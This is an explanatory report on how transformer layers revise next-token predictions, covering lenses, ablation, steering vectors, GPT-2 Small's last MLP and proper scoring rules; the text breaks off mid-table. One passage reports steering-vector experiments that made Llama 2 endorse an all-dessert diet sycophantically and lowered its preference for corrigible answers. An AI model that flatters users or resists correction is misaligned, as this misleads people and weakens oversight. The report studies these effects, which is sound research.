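# When internal corrections in language models help and when they hurt, depending on the model's confidence

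## How a prediction forms inside a language model, and what counts as a correction

A language model is a neural network that takes text and gives a probability to every token (a word or fragment of a word) that could come next. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass the text through a series of layers. A rough prediction often exists well before the last layer, and the remaining layers revise it. These revisions improve the prediction on average, but some late ones improve it when the model's confidence is still low and worsen it when confidence is already high. Researchers and developers can also revise a prediction by adding a vector to the model's internal state while it runs, for instance to make it decline dangerous requests.

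In this report, a *correction* is any change that a component of the model, or a vector added from outside, makes to a prediction the model has already partly formed. The change counts as a correction even if it replaces a right answer with a wrong one. Most of the evidence comes from open models with between 124 million and about 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which are far smaller than the leading commercial systems.

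### From prompt to probabilities

*Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) traces a prompt through GPT-2 Medium, an early OpenAI model with 24 layers and 355 million parameters. The prompt contains a question about the capital of France and its answer, followed by "Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". The correct next token is "Warsaw".

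The model first looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token of the prompt. It then keeps one running vector per position, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this as the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers have added so far. Two parts of each layer add to it. The attention heads copy information from one position to another, which is the only way the vector at the final "A:" can receive information about Poland. The MLP, or feed-forward block, works on each position separately. It consists of neurons (3,072 per layer in GPT-2 Small), each of which adds its own fixed vector in proportion to how strongly the current state activates it. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues,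 2022) showed that one can read these additions as updates to the prediction, and that single neurons often raise the scores of a group of related tokens.

If h is the state that enters a layer and F(h) is what the layer computes from it, the state that leaves is h + F(h). A later layer can therefore remove something that an earlier layer wrote only by adding its negative.

After the last layer, three steps turn the residual vector into a prediction. The final normalization, usually LayerNorm, subtracts the average of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, which keeps the vector at about the same size. A large matrix, the unembedding, then turns the result into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. GPT-2 has 50,257 of them. Finally, the softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of the exponentials, which gives probabilities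 that sum to one. These probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to every logit changes nothing, but halving every logit flattens the distribution. A component can therefore change the model's confidence through the normalization. If it lengthens the residual vector in a direction that has almost no direct effect on the logits, the division shrinks the rest of the vector and narrows the gaps between logits. The model becomes less confident, but the order of the tokens hardly changes. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) reports last-layer neurons that work this way.

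In the Poland example, the state after layer 18 decodes to "Poland", the subject of the question. The attention heads of layer 19 leave that top token unchanged. The layer's MLP then adds its vector, which changes the top token to "Warsaw", the correct answer, and it stays "Warsaw" to the end. This MLP update is about the simplest form of a useful correction.

Merullo and colleagues then gave the model a meaningless repeating text whose expected next word was "China" and replaced the MLP outputs of several late layers with that vector. "Beijing" became the top prediction. Across the whole set of countries, the results were less consistent. The correct capital rose from roughly tenth place to third but came first only 21.3% of the time. In about 37% of cases the vector had no real effect, and it occasionally produced a wrong city, such as Vienna for Armenia. So the effect of adding the same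 vector depended on the state it was added to.

Other predictions form less directly. *LayerSkip* (2024) gives the example of a 32-layer model completing a line of code. The token "range" ranked first as early as layer 7, lost that rank between layers 22 and 26, and then regained it. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) tracked the top token more systematically, across the layers of four open models on Wikipedia text. In Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top tokens at the first layer were among the ten most frequent tokens in the corpus, compared with about a third at the output. Later layers replaced almost 80% of those early top tokens.

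### Three measures of confidence, and calibration

Confidence means how concentrated the output distribution is. Researchers commonly measure it in three ways, which a vocabulary of three tokens can illustrate. If the logits are about 1.95 for "Warsaw", 0.69 for "Poland" and 0 for "Kraków", softmax turns them into probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10.

The top probability is 0.70. Entropy is the sum of −p ln p over all tokens, here 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and highest, at ln 3 or 1.10, when all three are equally likely, so high entropy means low confidence. The logit margin is the gap between the two highest logits, which equals ln(0.70/0.20), or 1.25.

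| Warsaw / Poland / Kraków | Top probability | Entropy (nats) | Logit margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 / 0.20 / 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| 0.70 / 0.15 / 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 1.54 |
| first row with all logits halved | 0.52 | 1.02 | 0.63 |

Moving 0.05 from "Poland" to "Kraków" leaves the top probability unchanged. The model is now more confident as measured by the margin, but slightly less confident as measured by entropy. Real vocabularies of fifty thousand tokens or more leave far more room for such disagreement, so a claim that a correction hurts "confident" predictions is incomplete without a stated measure of confidence. Halving the logits, by contrast, lowers confidence by all three measures and keeps the tokens in the same order.

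Calibration, unlike these measures, depends on the right answer. It is the agreement between stated probability and observed frequency. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard illustration: out of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), they sort predictions into bins by top probability, take the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average these differences, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions. If one bin has 60 predictions with an average confidence of 0.90, of which 48 are right (0.80), and another has 40 with an average confidence of 0.60, of which 26 are right (0.65), the ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

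A model can have a low ECE and still be inaccurate. For example, a model that is right 30% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 0.30 has an ECE of zero. Accuracy can also improve while the quality of the probabilities gets worse. When Guo and colleagues trained an image classifier, its test error fell from 29% to 27% during a period when its log loss, a penalty for giving the correct answer a low probability, rose. A correction can have the same mixed effect, so whether it counts as help or harm may depend on the score used.

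### Reading a prediction before it is finished

To tell whether a layer corrected a prediction, we need to know what the prediction was before that layer. The oldest tool for this is the logit lens, which the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced in *interpreting GPT*, a 2020 post about GPT-2. It applies the final normalization and the unembedding directly to the state at an intermediate layer, skipping the remaining layers. The readings of "Poland" at layer 18 and "Warsaw" at layer 19 came from this method. In GPT-2, early readings are often nonsense or shallow guesses, and later ones get closer to the final distribution, though not always gradually. In a passage where the word "plasma" was clearly about to be repeated, it became the top prediction only in the very last layers.

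The logit lens assumes that middle layers represent information in the same format the last layer uses, and in many models they do not. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) got no interpretable predictions from GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top reading in more than half the layers was often the input token. The lens was also consistently biased towards some tokens. Their tuned lens first replaces the state h with Ah + b, where the matrix A and the offset b are specific to the layer, and then decodes as before. They trained A and b to bring the reading as close as possible to the model's own final distribution. Because the target is the model's output and not the true next token, training does not reward the lens for learning facts that the model lacks. On models of up to 20 billion parameters,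 the tuned lens's readings were less biased and predicted text better than the logit lens's.

That training target has a drawback. As *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) recounts, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) object in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that the tuned lens learns a correlation: when a prompt requires an unspoken intermediate step, the lens tends to skip it and show the final answer. On the capital question, it could show "Warsaw" at layers where the state still mostly encodes "Poland", and the correction would seem to happen earlier than it did. Gurnee and colleagues use a Jacobian lens, which estimates how a small change in the state would alter the output at the present and later positions, averaged over a thousand prompts. It measures what a state disposes the model to say at some point, which differs from the likely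 next token, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out. The two older lenses remain the usual choice for following the next-token prediction. When Gurnee and colleagues applied their lens to a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the readings switched to the imminent next token only in the final few layers.

No lens shows everything a layer contains. *PatchLens* (2026) warns that information later layers depend on may never appear as a top token. A lens reading alone therefore cannot establish what caused a change.

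### Removing a component, or adding a vector

Ablation tests a component's causal effect on the prediction. The experimenter removes the component's output, runs the rest of the model as usual and compares the result with the original prediction. If the correct token, "Warsaw", loses probability without the MLP of layer 19, that MLP was helping, and if the token gains probability, the MLP was hurting the prediction on that input.

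An ablation can replace a component's output with zero or with another value. Zero is simple, but Belrose and colleagues point out that it is somewhat arbitrary, since later computation may rely on the component's average output as a constant. Mean ablation substitutes that average. For a single neuron with activation n, average activation n̄ and output vector w, the state h becomes h + (n̄ − n)w, which removes only the neuron's deviation from its average on this token. An ablation can still understate what a component normally contributes, because later layers sometimes compensate for damage to earlier ones, an effect called self-repair.

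Adding a steering vector is the reverse operation. The experimenter runs the model on two contrasting sets of texts, records the residual stream at one layer, and subtracts one average from the other to get a vector v. When the model is later used, the experimenter changes its state h at that layer to h + αv, where α is the steering strength and a negative α steers in the opposite direction. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) built v from a single pair of prompts. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) averaged over many pairs and added the result at every position after the user's prompt. Each pair contained the same multiple-choice question twice, once with the answer letter showing the behaviour and once with the opposite letter.

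When asked about eating only dessert for all meals, Llama 2 7B Chat called it a great idea with a sycophancy vector added at a multiplier (α) of 2, and declined to recommend it at α = −2. On multiple-choice questions about corrigibility (accepting changes to oneself), a vector at α = 1 raised the 13-billion-parameter model's average probability for the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and at α = −1 lowered it to 0.45. Larger multipliers degraded the writing, so the experimenters limited the range.

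The same α can make a small or large change, because the residual stream differs in size between layers and between models. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) therefore also reports the length of αv divided by the typical length of the residual stream at that layer. For example, an added vector of length 10 is 10% of the stream's length where the stream has length 100, and 50% where it has length 20. Any vector as long as αv might disturb the model, whatever its direction, so a sensible control is a random vector of equal length, as in *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026).

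### Four proposed stages

Ablation and the logit lens together suggest that a model's layers do different jobs depending on their depth, though the divisions are rough. Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in open models. The models kept 72–95% of their original top-token accuracy. Changes to the middle layers did the least damage, while changes to the first layer wrecked the output of every model. From these and other measurements on models with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters, they propose four stages of processing.

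In the first stage, *detokenization*, the model joins word fragments and neighbouring words into units. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) later located this step at layer 1 of Llama2-7B and found that it spans one to ten layers across twelve models. During *feature engineering*, the model works out what the words mean in context. Simple classifiers trained on the middle layers are best at telling a river bank from a financial bank, but the logit-lens entropy there is still high, so little of this information has reached the prediction. *Prediction ensembling* starts around the model's midpoint, where neurons that promote particular tokens appear and entropy begins to fall.

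The last stage, *residual sharpening*, matters most here. Near the end of the network, neurons that suppress tokens outnumber those that promote them, the MLPs add larger vectors, and the output distribution narrows to its final form. Lad and colleagues tested the idea by running some blocks of layers twice. Repeating blocks from the later half lowered the entropy of the output, and repeating those at about 80–90% of the depth also improved benchmark scores. The division into stages is a hypothesis about average behavior. Its boundaries are approximate, stages can overlap within a layer, and individual tokens may deviate from the pattern.

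Sharpening helps when the leading token is right. But the final layers run on every token, including those whose prediction needed no more work, and steering at a fixed strength adds the same vector to every state. *Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) reports that in GPT-2 Small, the last MLP's average effect turns from helpful to harmful as more of seven specific neurons become active. A *crossover* is the point at which an average effect changes sign. If a correction applied to every input helps some and hurts others, does the sign of its effect depend on the model's confidence, the strength of the correction, the type of input, or something correlated with one of these?

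## The last MLP of GPT-2 Small, where help turns to harm

GPT-2 Small has 124 million parameters and 12 layers, numbered 0 to 11. The MLP of layer 11 is the last component that can revise a prediction before the final normalization and the unembedding. Peter Balogh examined this MLP neuron by neuron in two papers. In March, *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (Balogh, 2026) identified the neurons that define the consensus level, and an April paper reported the crossover. Both papers used WikiText-103, a standard collection of Wikipedia articles.

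### How Balogh picked the neurons

Balogh wanted to know which tokens need the MLP's nonlinearity, and confidence played no part in the selection. A linear map multiplies its input by a fixed matrix and adds a fixed vector. An MLP can do more, because each neuron applies a curved function that outputs almost zero for strongly negative inputs and passes strongly positive ones nearly unchanged. Balogh fitted the best linear approximation of the layer-11 MLP to its recorded inputs and outputs, then measured the distance between the real output and the approximation on each token. On tokens where the distance is small, a linear map would have done almost as well.

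From 500,000 tokens, Balogh took the 25% with the shortest distance and the 5% with the longest, and counted how often each of the 3,072 neurons was active in each group. A neuron counted as active if its output exceeded 0.1. Eight neurons showed the largest shifts:

| Neuron | Active on the most linear 25% of tokens | Active on the most nonlinear 5% |
|---|---|---|
| N2123 | 0.4% | 80.7% |
| N2 | 99.1% | 26.1% |
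| N2361 | 93.2% | 22.6% |
| N2460 | 86.1% | 19.8% |
| N2928 | 80.4% | 16.2% |
| N1831 | 79.9% | 17.7% |
| N1245 | 82.3% | 20.8% |
| N2600 | 74.7% | 16.1% |

Seven of them are active by default and mostly inactive on tokens that need nonlinear processing. These are the consensus neurons, and a token's consensus level is the number of them active on it, from 0/7 to 7/7. N2123 follows the opposite pattern, and its activation rate drops with each step up in consensus level, from 94.7% of tokens at 0/7 to 0.5% at 7/7. The average length of the vector that the MLP adds also drops at every step, from 194 to 70.

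With 3,072 neurons to choose from, a pattern like this might appear by chance. Balogh therefore drew 1,000 random sets of seven frequently active neurons and one rarely active neuron. In the real set, the rare neuron's activity changes by 94 percentage points between 0/7 and 7/7, while the largest change in any random set was 53.5 points. The pattern was also absent from an untrained copy of the model. It held at activity thresholds from 0.01 to 1.0, although the change fell to 23 points at the highest threshold.

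The idea that the MLP contains a switch has weaker support. Balogh describes N2123 and each consensus neuron as 93–98% mutually exclusive, a "hard IF/ELSE". That percentage is the share of tokens with only one of the pair active, out of all tokens with at least one active. N2 is active on 78.3% of all tokens and N2123 on 11.3%, and the percentage would be high for almost any pair with those rates. N2 was active on 18,259 of the roughly 56,500 tokens where N2123 was active, or about a third. If the two were independent, the overlap would have been about 44,200 tokens, so they do tend not to be active together, but with many exceptions. In the random control, 220 of the 1,000 sets scored higher on exclusivity than the real one.

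### The exception handler

The April paper extends the group to 27 neurons and describes a three-tier "exception handler", a programmer's term for code that takes over when the normal procedure fails. The first tier, the Core, has five neurons, including N2123. They tend to be active together and push the prediction towards function words such as "the". Ten Differentiators lower the scores of wrong candidates, and five Specialists respond to structural boundaries in the text. The other seven are the consensus neurons. Balogh could not reduce the remaining 3,040 or so neurons to readable rules.

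Balogh traced the effect of each tier on the prompt "In 1969, astronauts landed on the". The attention heads have already supplied "moon" before the MLP, and the state decodes to it. The Core then shifts the prediction towards "the", the Differentiators suppress wrong candidates, and the unnamed neurons bring "moon" back, with probability distributed differently over the other tokens. Ten of 12 prompts followed this sequence.

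Removing N2123 does almost nothing, even though it appears to be the neuron that triggers this behavior. When Balogh set it to zero, perplexity changed by less than 0.1% at every consensus level. Perplexity is the exponential of the average log loss, and lower is better; a perplexity of 10 means the model typically gives the correct token a probability of one in ten. Forcing N2123 on where the consensus neurons were active had no measurable effect either. N2123 indicates which state the MLP is in but does not produce that state. Its output vector has a cosine similarity of 0.838 with the average of the consensus neurons' vectors (1 would mean the same direction), so it promotes much the same tokens as they do.

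Even removing the whole exception handler raised perplexity by only 2.1% in the April paper, while removing the entire MLP raised it by 16.9% in March. The samples differ, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the unnamed neurons provide most of the MLP's benefit. The labels also don't establish what the named neurons do. Four of them, including N2123, are among the six entropy neurons that Stolfo and colleagues studied two years earlier.

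The April paper found that neurons in this MLP can hurt factual recall. In 2022, Dai and colleagues had proposed a way to find "knowledge neurons", the neurons that store a given fact. Balogh applied it to this MLP on 20 factual prompts. On average, 7.3 of the top 20 neurons for a fact were among the 27 named ones, compared with 0.18 expected from a uniform random draw. Balogh concedes that this baseline is generous, since the method selects influential neurons and the named ones are influential. Zeroing these neurons made the right answer more likely in 17 of the 20 cases, though it should have made it less likely if they stored the facts. The average gain was 8.0 percentage points and the largest was 24.3. In five attempts, copying the neurons' activations from a prompt about one country to a prompt about another never transferred the capital.

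So on these prompts the neurons were suppressing a correct answer that earlier components had produced. Balogh explains this as a tradeoff in which the handler helps in the common case, where a function word comes next, but hurts rare factual completions.

*Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) had already reached a similar view by a different method. It reports that the final layer of GPT-2 suppresses the correct capital on prompts about countries, and interprets this as a guard against overconfidence, in which the last MLP shifts the prediction towards tokens that are safe on average over the training text. Subtracting the constant part of the final layer's contribution, estimated by regression, reduced the suppression. The paper calls its account of the final MLP anecdotal because it tested the account only in the GPT-2 family.

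### The crossover

The April paper's central measurement covers 204,800 tokens. For each one, Balogh compared the probability of the correct next token before and after the MLP, and then averaged the change within each consensus level:

| Consensus level | Mean change in the correct token's probability |
|---|---|
| 0/7 | +0.187 |
| 4/7 | +0.014 |
| 5/7 | −0.004 |
| 7/7 | −0.020 |

The sign changes between 4/7 and 5/7. Balogh estimated the sampling error by bootstrapping, recomputing the averages many times on random resamples of the data. The 95% confidence intervals exclude zero at every level, including the two on either side of the crossover, where the averages are tiny. These intervals cover only sampling error within this text and this model, so the crossover might fall elsewhere with another collection of text or another definition of "active".

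The harm at 7/7 is about a ninth of the benefit at 0/7, but it affects far more tokens. Only about 0.1% of the tokens in the April sample are at 0/7, so the benefit there, the most striking number in the table, is based on roughly 200 tokens.

### Removing the MLP hurts at every level

If the MLP lowers the correct token's probability at high consensus, removing it there should improve the model. Balogh had already run this ablation in March, zeroing the entire output of the layer-11 MLP and recording perplexity by consensus level on 499,224 tokens. The last column gives the average factor by which the MLP multiplies the correct token's probability, from the same run, and a factor below 1 means the MLP makes the correct token less likely.

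| Consensus level | Share of tokens | Perplexity with MLP | Perplexity without MLP | Increase on removal | Probability factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0/7 | 2.3% | 5.4 | 7.7 | 43.3% | 1.15 |
| 1/7 | 3.8% | 7.3 | 9.7 | 32.6% | 1.08 |
| 2/7 | 3.8% | 12.2 | 16.1 | 31.6% | 1.05 |
| 3/7 | 5.2% | 20.3 | 25.7 | 26.7% | 1.03 |
| 4/7 | 10.6% | 19.5 | 23.3 | 19.1% | 0.97 |
| 5/7 | 19.1% | 39.1 | 46.0 | 17.6% | 0.94 |
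| 6/7 | 29.2% | 49.3 | 56.5 | 14.7% | 0.90 |
| 7/7 | 25.9% | 39.5 | 43.5 | 10.1% | 0.85 |

Measured by perplexity, the MLP helps at every level from 0/7 to 7/7. It helps most at 0/7 and least at 7/7, where removing it still raises perplexity by 10.1%. This contradicts the April table, where the MLP does harm from 5/7 upwards. The difference between the two samples cannot explain the contradiction, because the March data alone contain it. At 7/7, the MLP multiplies the correct token's probability by 0.85 on average, yet removing it raises perplexity on the same tokens.

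Balogh concluded from the probability factor that the MLP's contribution at high consensus is noise, and that such tokens would benefit from skipping it. The perplexity results from the same experiment do not support that advice, because skipping the MLP raises perplexity, which language models are trained to lower, at every consensus level.

The two papers also put the crossover at different levels. In March the factor is already below 1 at 4/7, while in April the average change at 4/7 is still positive. That level accounts for a tenth of all tokens. Based on the March factor, the MLP lowers the correct token's probability at levels that cover about 85% of the text. Moving the crossover up one level reduces this to about 74%. The crossover is higher still when measured by the correct token's rank among all candidates, which was also reported in March. The rank improves by an average of 13.4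 places at 6/7 and worsens only at 7/7, by 4.9 places.

A broader measurement in the April paper is more favorable to the last layer. The logit lens ranks the correct token first on 34.4% of tokens after layer 10 and 39.0% after layer 11. The tuned lens shows a smaller gain, from 37.3% to 39.0%. Both gains include the effect of layer 11's attention heads, so they can't be attributed to the MLP alone. Under the tuned lens, the correct token ranks first for the first time at layer 11 on 3.0% of tokens. Since the net gain is only 1.7 points, layer 11 must have removed a correct token from first place on at least 1.3% of tokens.

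### Does the consensus level measure confidence?

The crossover is relevant to confidence only if consensus tracks confidence. The best evidence that it does is in the April paper, where the average top probability before the MLP falls steadily from 0.249 at 7/7 consensus to 0.057 at 0/7. Balogh reports that this relationship holds after controlling for how common the tokens are. By this measure, the MLP helps when the model is less confident and hurts when it is more confident. But even at 7/7, the top token has an average probability of only about one in four, so the model is not close to certain in most of these predictions.

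The March data show the opposite pattern. Perplexity is lowest at 0/7, where it is 5.4, and rises to 39.5 at 7/7. Balogh explains that tokens at 0/7 are function words such as "a" and "to", after which the next word is easy to predict. In April, 27% of tokens at 0/7 are paragraph breaks and rare word fragments, and function words and punctuation dominate 7/7. The March perplexity and the April top probability at 0/7 cannot describe the same tokens, even though the two measures differ and a model can be confident and wrong. In March, perplexity at 0/7 without the MLP was 7.7, so the geometric mean of the correct token's probability was 0.13. The ordinary mean is never below the geometric mean, and the top probability is never below the correct token's, so the average top probability must have been at least 0.13. The April figure is less than half of that.

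The two papers therefore seem to apply the label 0/7 to different sets of tokens. The label covers 2.3% of the text in March and about 0.1% in April, which also suggests a difference. The consensus neurons are active more often in the April data, on 85% of tokens on average compared with 74.5% in March, so fewer tokens have none of them active. A lower threshold for "active" could produce such a shift, but lowering it from 0.1 to 0.01 raised the March average only to 79.2%. The April paper is also inconsistent about N2123, which is active on 11.3% of tokens in one table and 70.9% in another.

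The descriptions of the neurons have also changed. In March, Balogh labelled N2 "general punctuation" and N2460 "content words" after inspecting the tokens that activated them most, and warned that no independent check supported these labels. In the April descriptions, N2 marks the continuation of a clause and N2460 marks relations expressed by prepositions.

One experiment tested whether N2123 responds to difficult grammar. In "After the dog scratched the vet took off the muzzle", a reader may first take "the vet" as the object of "scratched" and have to start again at "took". Replacing "scratched" with "struggled" rules out that reading. Across 15 such pairs, GPT-2's surprisal at the word corresponding to "took" was usually higher in the ambiguous version, by a median of 3.1 bits, but N2123's activity at that word was nearly the same in both (0.105 and 0.102). With 15 pairs, the test could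 have detected only a large difference. Balogh takes this to mean that the handler depends on how predictable individual tokens are, not on sentence structure.

### Larger models

Balogh repeated the March analysis on GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) and did not find the pattern. In Medium, 58% of tokens had a consensus level of 0/7, none was above 3/7, and N2123 was active on about 2% of tokens at each level. In Large, N2123 became slightly more active as consensus rose, the reverse of its behaviour in Small.

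These tests are weak evidence about whether larger models have a crossover, because they reused GPT-2 Small's neuron numbers. A neuron's number is only its position in a list. Reordering an MLP's neurons along with their weights doesn't change the model's output, so there is no reason to expect similar neurons in the same positions in separately trained models. N2123 in GPT-2 Medium is effectively a random neuron. The Medium test also used layer 11 of 24, near the middle of the network, although according to the April paper, deeper models should have the structure in their final layer. A fair test would repeat the search in the last layer of each model and then measure the MLP's effect by level. Balogh acknowledges that the neurons have to be found again for each model and leaves this to future work.

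The MLP's small size could also explain a real failure to replicate. With only 3,072 neurons, it may have to switch sharply between kinds of processing because it has too few for anything more gradual. If so, the pattern should fade in wider models, such as Medium with 4,096 neurons per layer and Large with 5,120. Balogh calls this the most important alternative explanation. So far, the evidence for a crossover by consensus level comes from one researcher's work on one small model and one kind of text.

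### Replacing MLPs with linear maps

In *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, Balogh (2026) ran a related experiment on more models, six with 162 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Balogh replaced each MLP with a linear approximation, which removed only its nonlinearity. To fit the approximation for each layer, Balogh recorded the MLP's inputs x and outputs on 10,000 tokens, then used ridge regression, a form of least squares that penalizes large weights, to find the matrix W and offset b for which Wx + b best matches the outputs. The approximation can directly replace the MLP without further training.

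In most layers, replacing a single MLP raised perplexity only slightly. The increase was as little as 1.6% in GPT-2 Medium (layer 8) and no more than 3.7% at any layer of GPT-2 Large. Among the layers tested in Medium, the final one had the largest increase, 12.3%, so its MLP depends on its nonlinearity more than its neighbours do. Perplexity rose more in the Pythia models. In the largest, Pythia-2.8B, replacing the first MLP raised it by 513%.

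Balogh then added a gate, a rule that decides for each token whether to use the linear version or the full MLP. The simplest gate is a logistic regression on the MLP's input, with one weight per dimension and an offset, for a total of 1,025 parameters in GPT-2 Medium. To train it, Balogh computed each token's log loss both ways. Balogh labeled a token safe for the linear version if switching to it raised the loss by no more than the median amount, and trained the gate to predict these labels.

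The gates in GPT-2 Medium were poor at recognizing which tokens needed the MLP. Given one token that needed it and one that could safely use the linear version, they ranked the pair correctly only 54–61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They could still send a quarter to a half of all tokens through the linear version while raising perplexity by less than 1%, because most mistakes barely increased the loss. At layer 12, the median increase was 0.003, and only 5% of tokens had an increase above 0.45.

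The gated model did slightly better than the original at four of the 23 layers tested in GPT-2 Medium. The best result, at layer 9, lowered perplexity by 0.10% with 35% of tokens on the linear path. Balogh tried four gate designs at each layer and reported the best one, which may explain part of a gain this small. GPT-2 Large improved at 11 of 36 layers, by at most 0.25%, and Pythia-2.8B improved at one of 32.

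Balogh achieved much larger gains by permanently replacing the MLPs of layers 10 to 13 in GPT-2 Medium and letting the rest of the model adapt. The replacement alone raised perplexity from 22.98 to 27.09, but 2,000 steps of further training on Wikipedia text lowered it to 20.64, 10.2% below the original model's. Balogh concludes that the nonlinear MLPs in these layers had been "actively harmful".

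The control experiment undermines that conclusion, because further training on Wikipedia text improves the model's score on Wikipedia text anyway:

| Version of GPT-2 Medium | Change in perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|
| Four MLPs replaced, 2,000 training steps | −10.2% |
| Four MLPs replaced, training continued | −13.5% |
| No MLP replaced, further training only | −14.8% |
| Four MLPs mixed with linear versions by trained gates | −17.3% |

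The ordinary model with all its MLPs intact gained more from training than the model with four of them replaced. Only the gated version beat it. In that version, Balogh froze everything except the gates, which blend the linear and nonlinear paths and settled at about 64% linear. This suggests that some tokens are better off with less nonlinearity in these layers, but it is no reason to remove the nonlinearity entirely. The improvement also appeared only on Wikipedia. On LAMBADA, a set of fiction passages, perplexity rose by 38.6% with the four MLPs replaced and by 19.7% with the gates. Balogh attributes these increases to the narrow training text.

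Balogh also looked for what distinguishes the tokens that need the full MLP. At first the gates seemed to separate function words from content words. Balogh tested this by listing 221 tokens that had needed the nonlinearity at layer 12 in one set of Wikipedia articles and checking them in another. Of the 149 that appeared often enough to compare, fewer than a third still needed it, and for 27% the linear version now did better. The need depended on the context and hardly at all on the word, so labels such as "general punctuation" deserve caution when they rest on a single collection of text. Confidence did not explain much either. Balogh fitted regressions on 13 features of each token, including its frequency, its part of speech and the entropy of the next-token prediction. Together these explained 0.2% of the variation in need at layer 1, 1.3% at layer 12 and 0.8% at layer 23, the last layer.

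## Why the same correction looks harmful under one score and helpful under another

On tokens at 7/7 consensus, the last MLP of GPT-2 Small lowers the average probability of the correct token but improves perplexity. Both results can be right because the two scores measure different things. If a model is usually right, the average probability of the correct answer falls whenever the model becomes less sure, even if it was far too sure before. A correction that reduces overconfidence can therefore appear to damage confident predictions. The calculations below, including the new reading of Balogh's tables, are this report's own analysis unless the text names a source.

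### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule turns a probability forecast and the actual outcome into a number. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule *proper* if forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probabilities they believe. If S(P, Q) is the average score of forecast P when outcomes follow the distribution Q, and higher is better, then a proper rule satisfies S(Q, Q) ≥ S(P, Q) for every P and Q. It is *strictly proper* if equality holds only when P = Q. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), most work since the 2007 journal version of that paper has treated scores as losses, where lower is better and the inequality is reversed.

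Log loss and the Brier score are both strictly proper. The Brier score adds up the squared gaps between the stated probabilities and the outcome (1 for the answer that occurred, 0 for the others). Accuracy is proper but not strictly proper, because it depends only on which answer ranks first. A forecaster who gives an answer a probability of 0.51 gets the same accuracy score as one who gives it 0.99.

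The plain probability of the correct answer is not a proper score. Take a two-way question where the model's preferred answer is right with frequency q and the model gives it probability p. The correct answer then has an average probability of

qp + (1 − q)(1 − p).

Each increase of 0.01 in p changes the expected score by 0.01 × (2q − 1), which is positive whenever q is above one half. The best choice of p is therefore 1, whether q is 0.55 or 0.95. *Properization* (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2019) shows that this score becomes plain accuracy if forecasters always choose the p that maximizes their expected score.

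In the following example, the preferred answer is right 85% of the time:

| Stated probability p | Accuracy | Mean probability of the correct answer | Log loss | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.850 | infinite | 0.300 |
| 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.815 | 0.493 | 0.275 |
| 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.745 | 0.423 | 0.255 |

If a model is right 85% of the time, a correction that moves its stated probability p from 0.95 to 0.85 makes that probability exactly right. Both strictly proper scores improve and accuracy stays the same, but the mean probability assigned to the correct answer falls by 0.07.

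Averaging the logarithm of the probability avoids this problem, and there is little room for other choices. Gneiting and Raftery cite a 1979 result by Bernardo that, under regularity conditions, any proper score that depends only on the probability of the actual outcome is a version of the logarithmic score. (Two-way questions are an exception, because one probability determines the other.)

Mean probability is the chance that an answer drawn at random from the model's distribution is correct. It can also be a good training objective. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, fine-tuned language models to maximize it instead of minimizing log loss. In mathematics, where two of the models already gave the training tokens average probabilities of 0.76 and 0.81, maximizing mean probability worked much better. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 36.5 on five benchmarks, compared with 22.7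 after training on log loss. On medical questions, where the average probability was about 0.50, the two objectives performed about equally. On unfamiliar text puzzles, where the average was about 0.01, log loss was better.

The difference comes from how strongly each token affects training. The push on the correct token's logit is proportional to 1 − p under log loss and to p(1 − p) under plain probability, so a correct token with a probability of 0.01 has a hundredth of the influence under plain probability that it has under log loss. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) calls the plain-probability objective "recently popularized" and compares it with log loss. The plain-probability objective suits a developer who wants more right answers from a model that already knows the subject, but it favors overconfidence when used to test whether a correction improved the model's probabilities.

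### How a score can create a crossover

Suppose a correction lowers the model's confidence on two groups of two-choice questions. In the first group, the model is very confident and usually right. In the second, it is less confident and wrong more than half the time, as it might be on trick questions.

| Group | Accuracy | Stated probability | Mean probability of the correct answer | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
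| More confident | 0.85 | 0.95 → 0.85 | 0.815 → 0.745 | 0.493 → 0.423 |
| Less confident | 0.40 | 0.70 → 0.60 | 0.460 → 0.480 | 0.865 → 0.754 |

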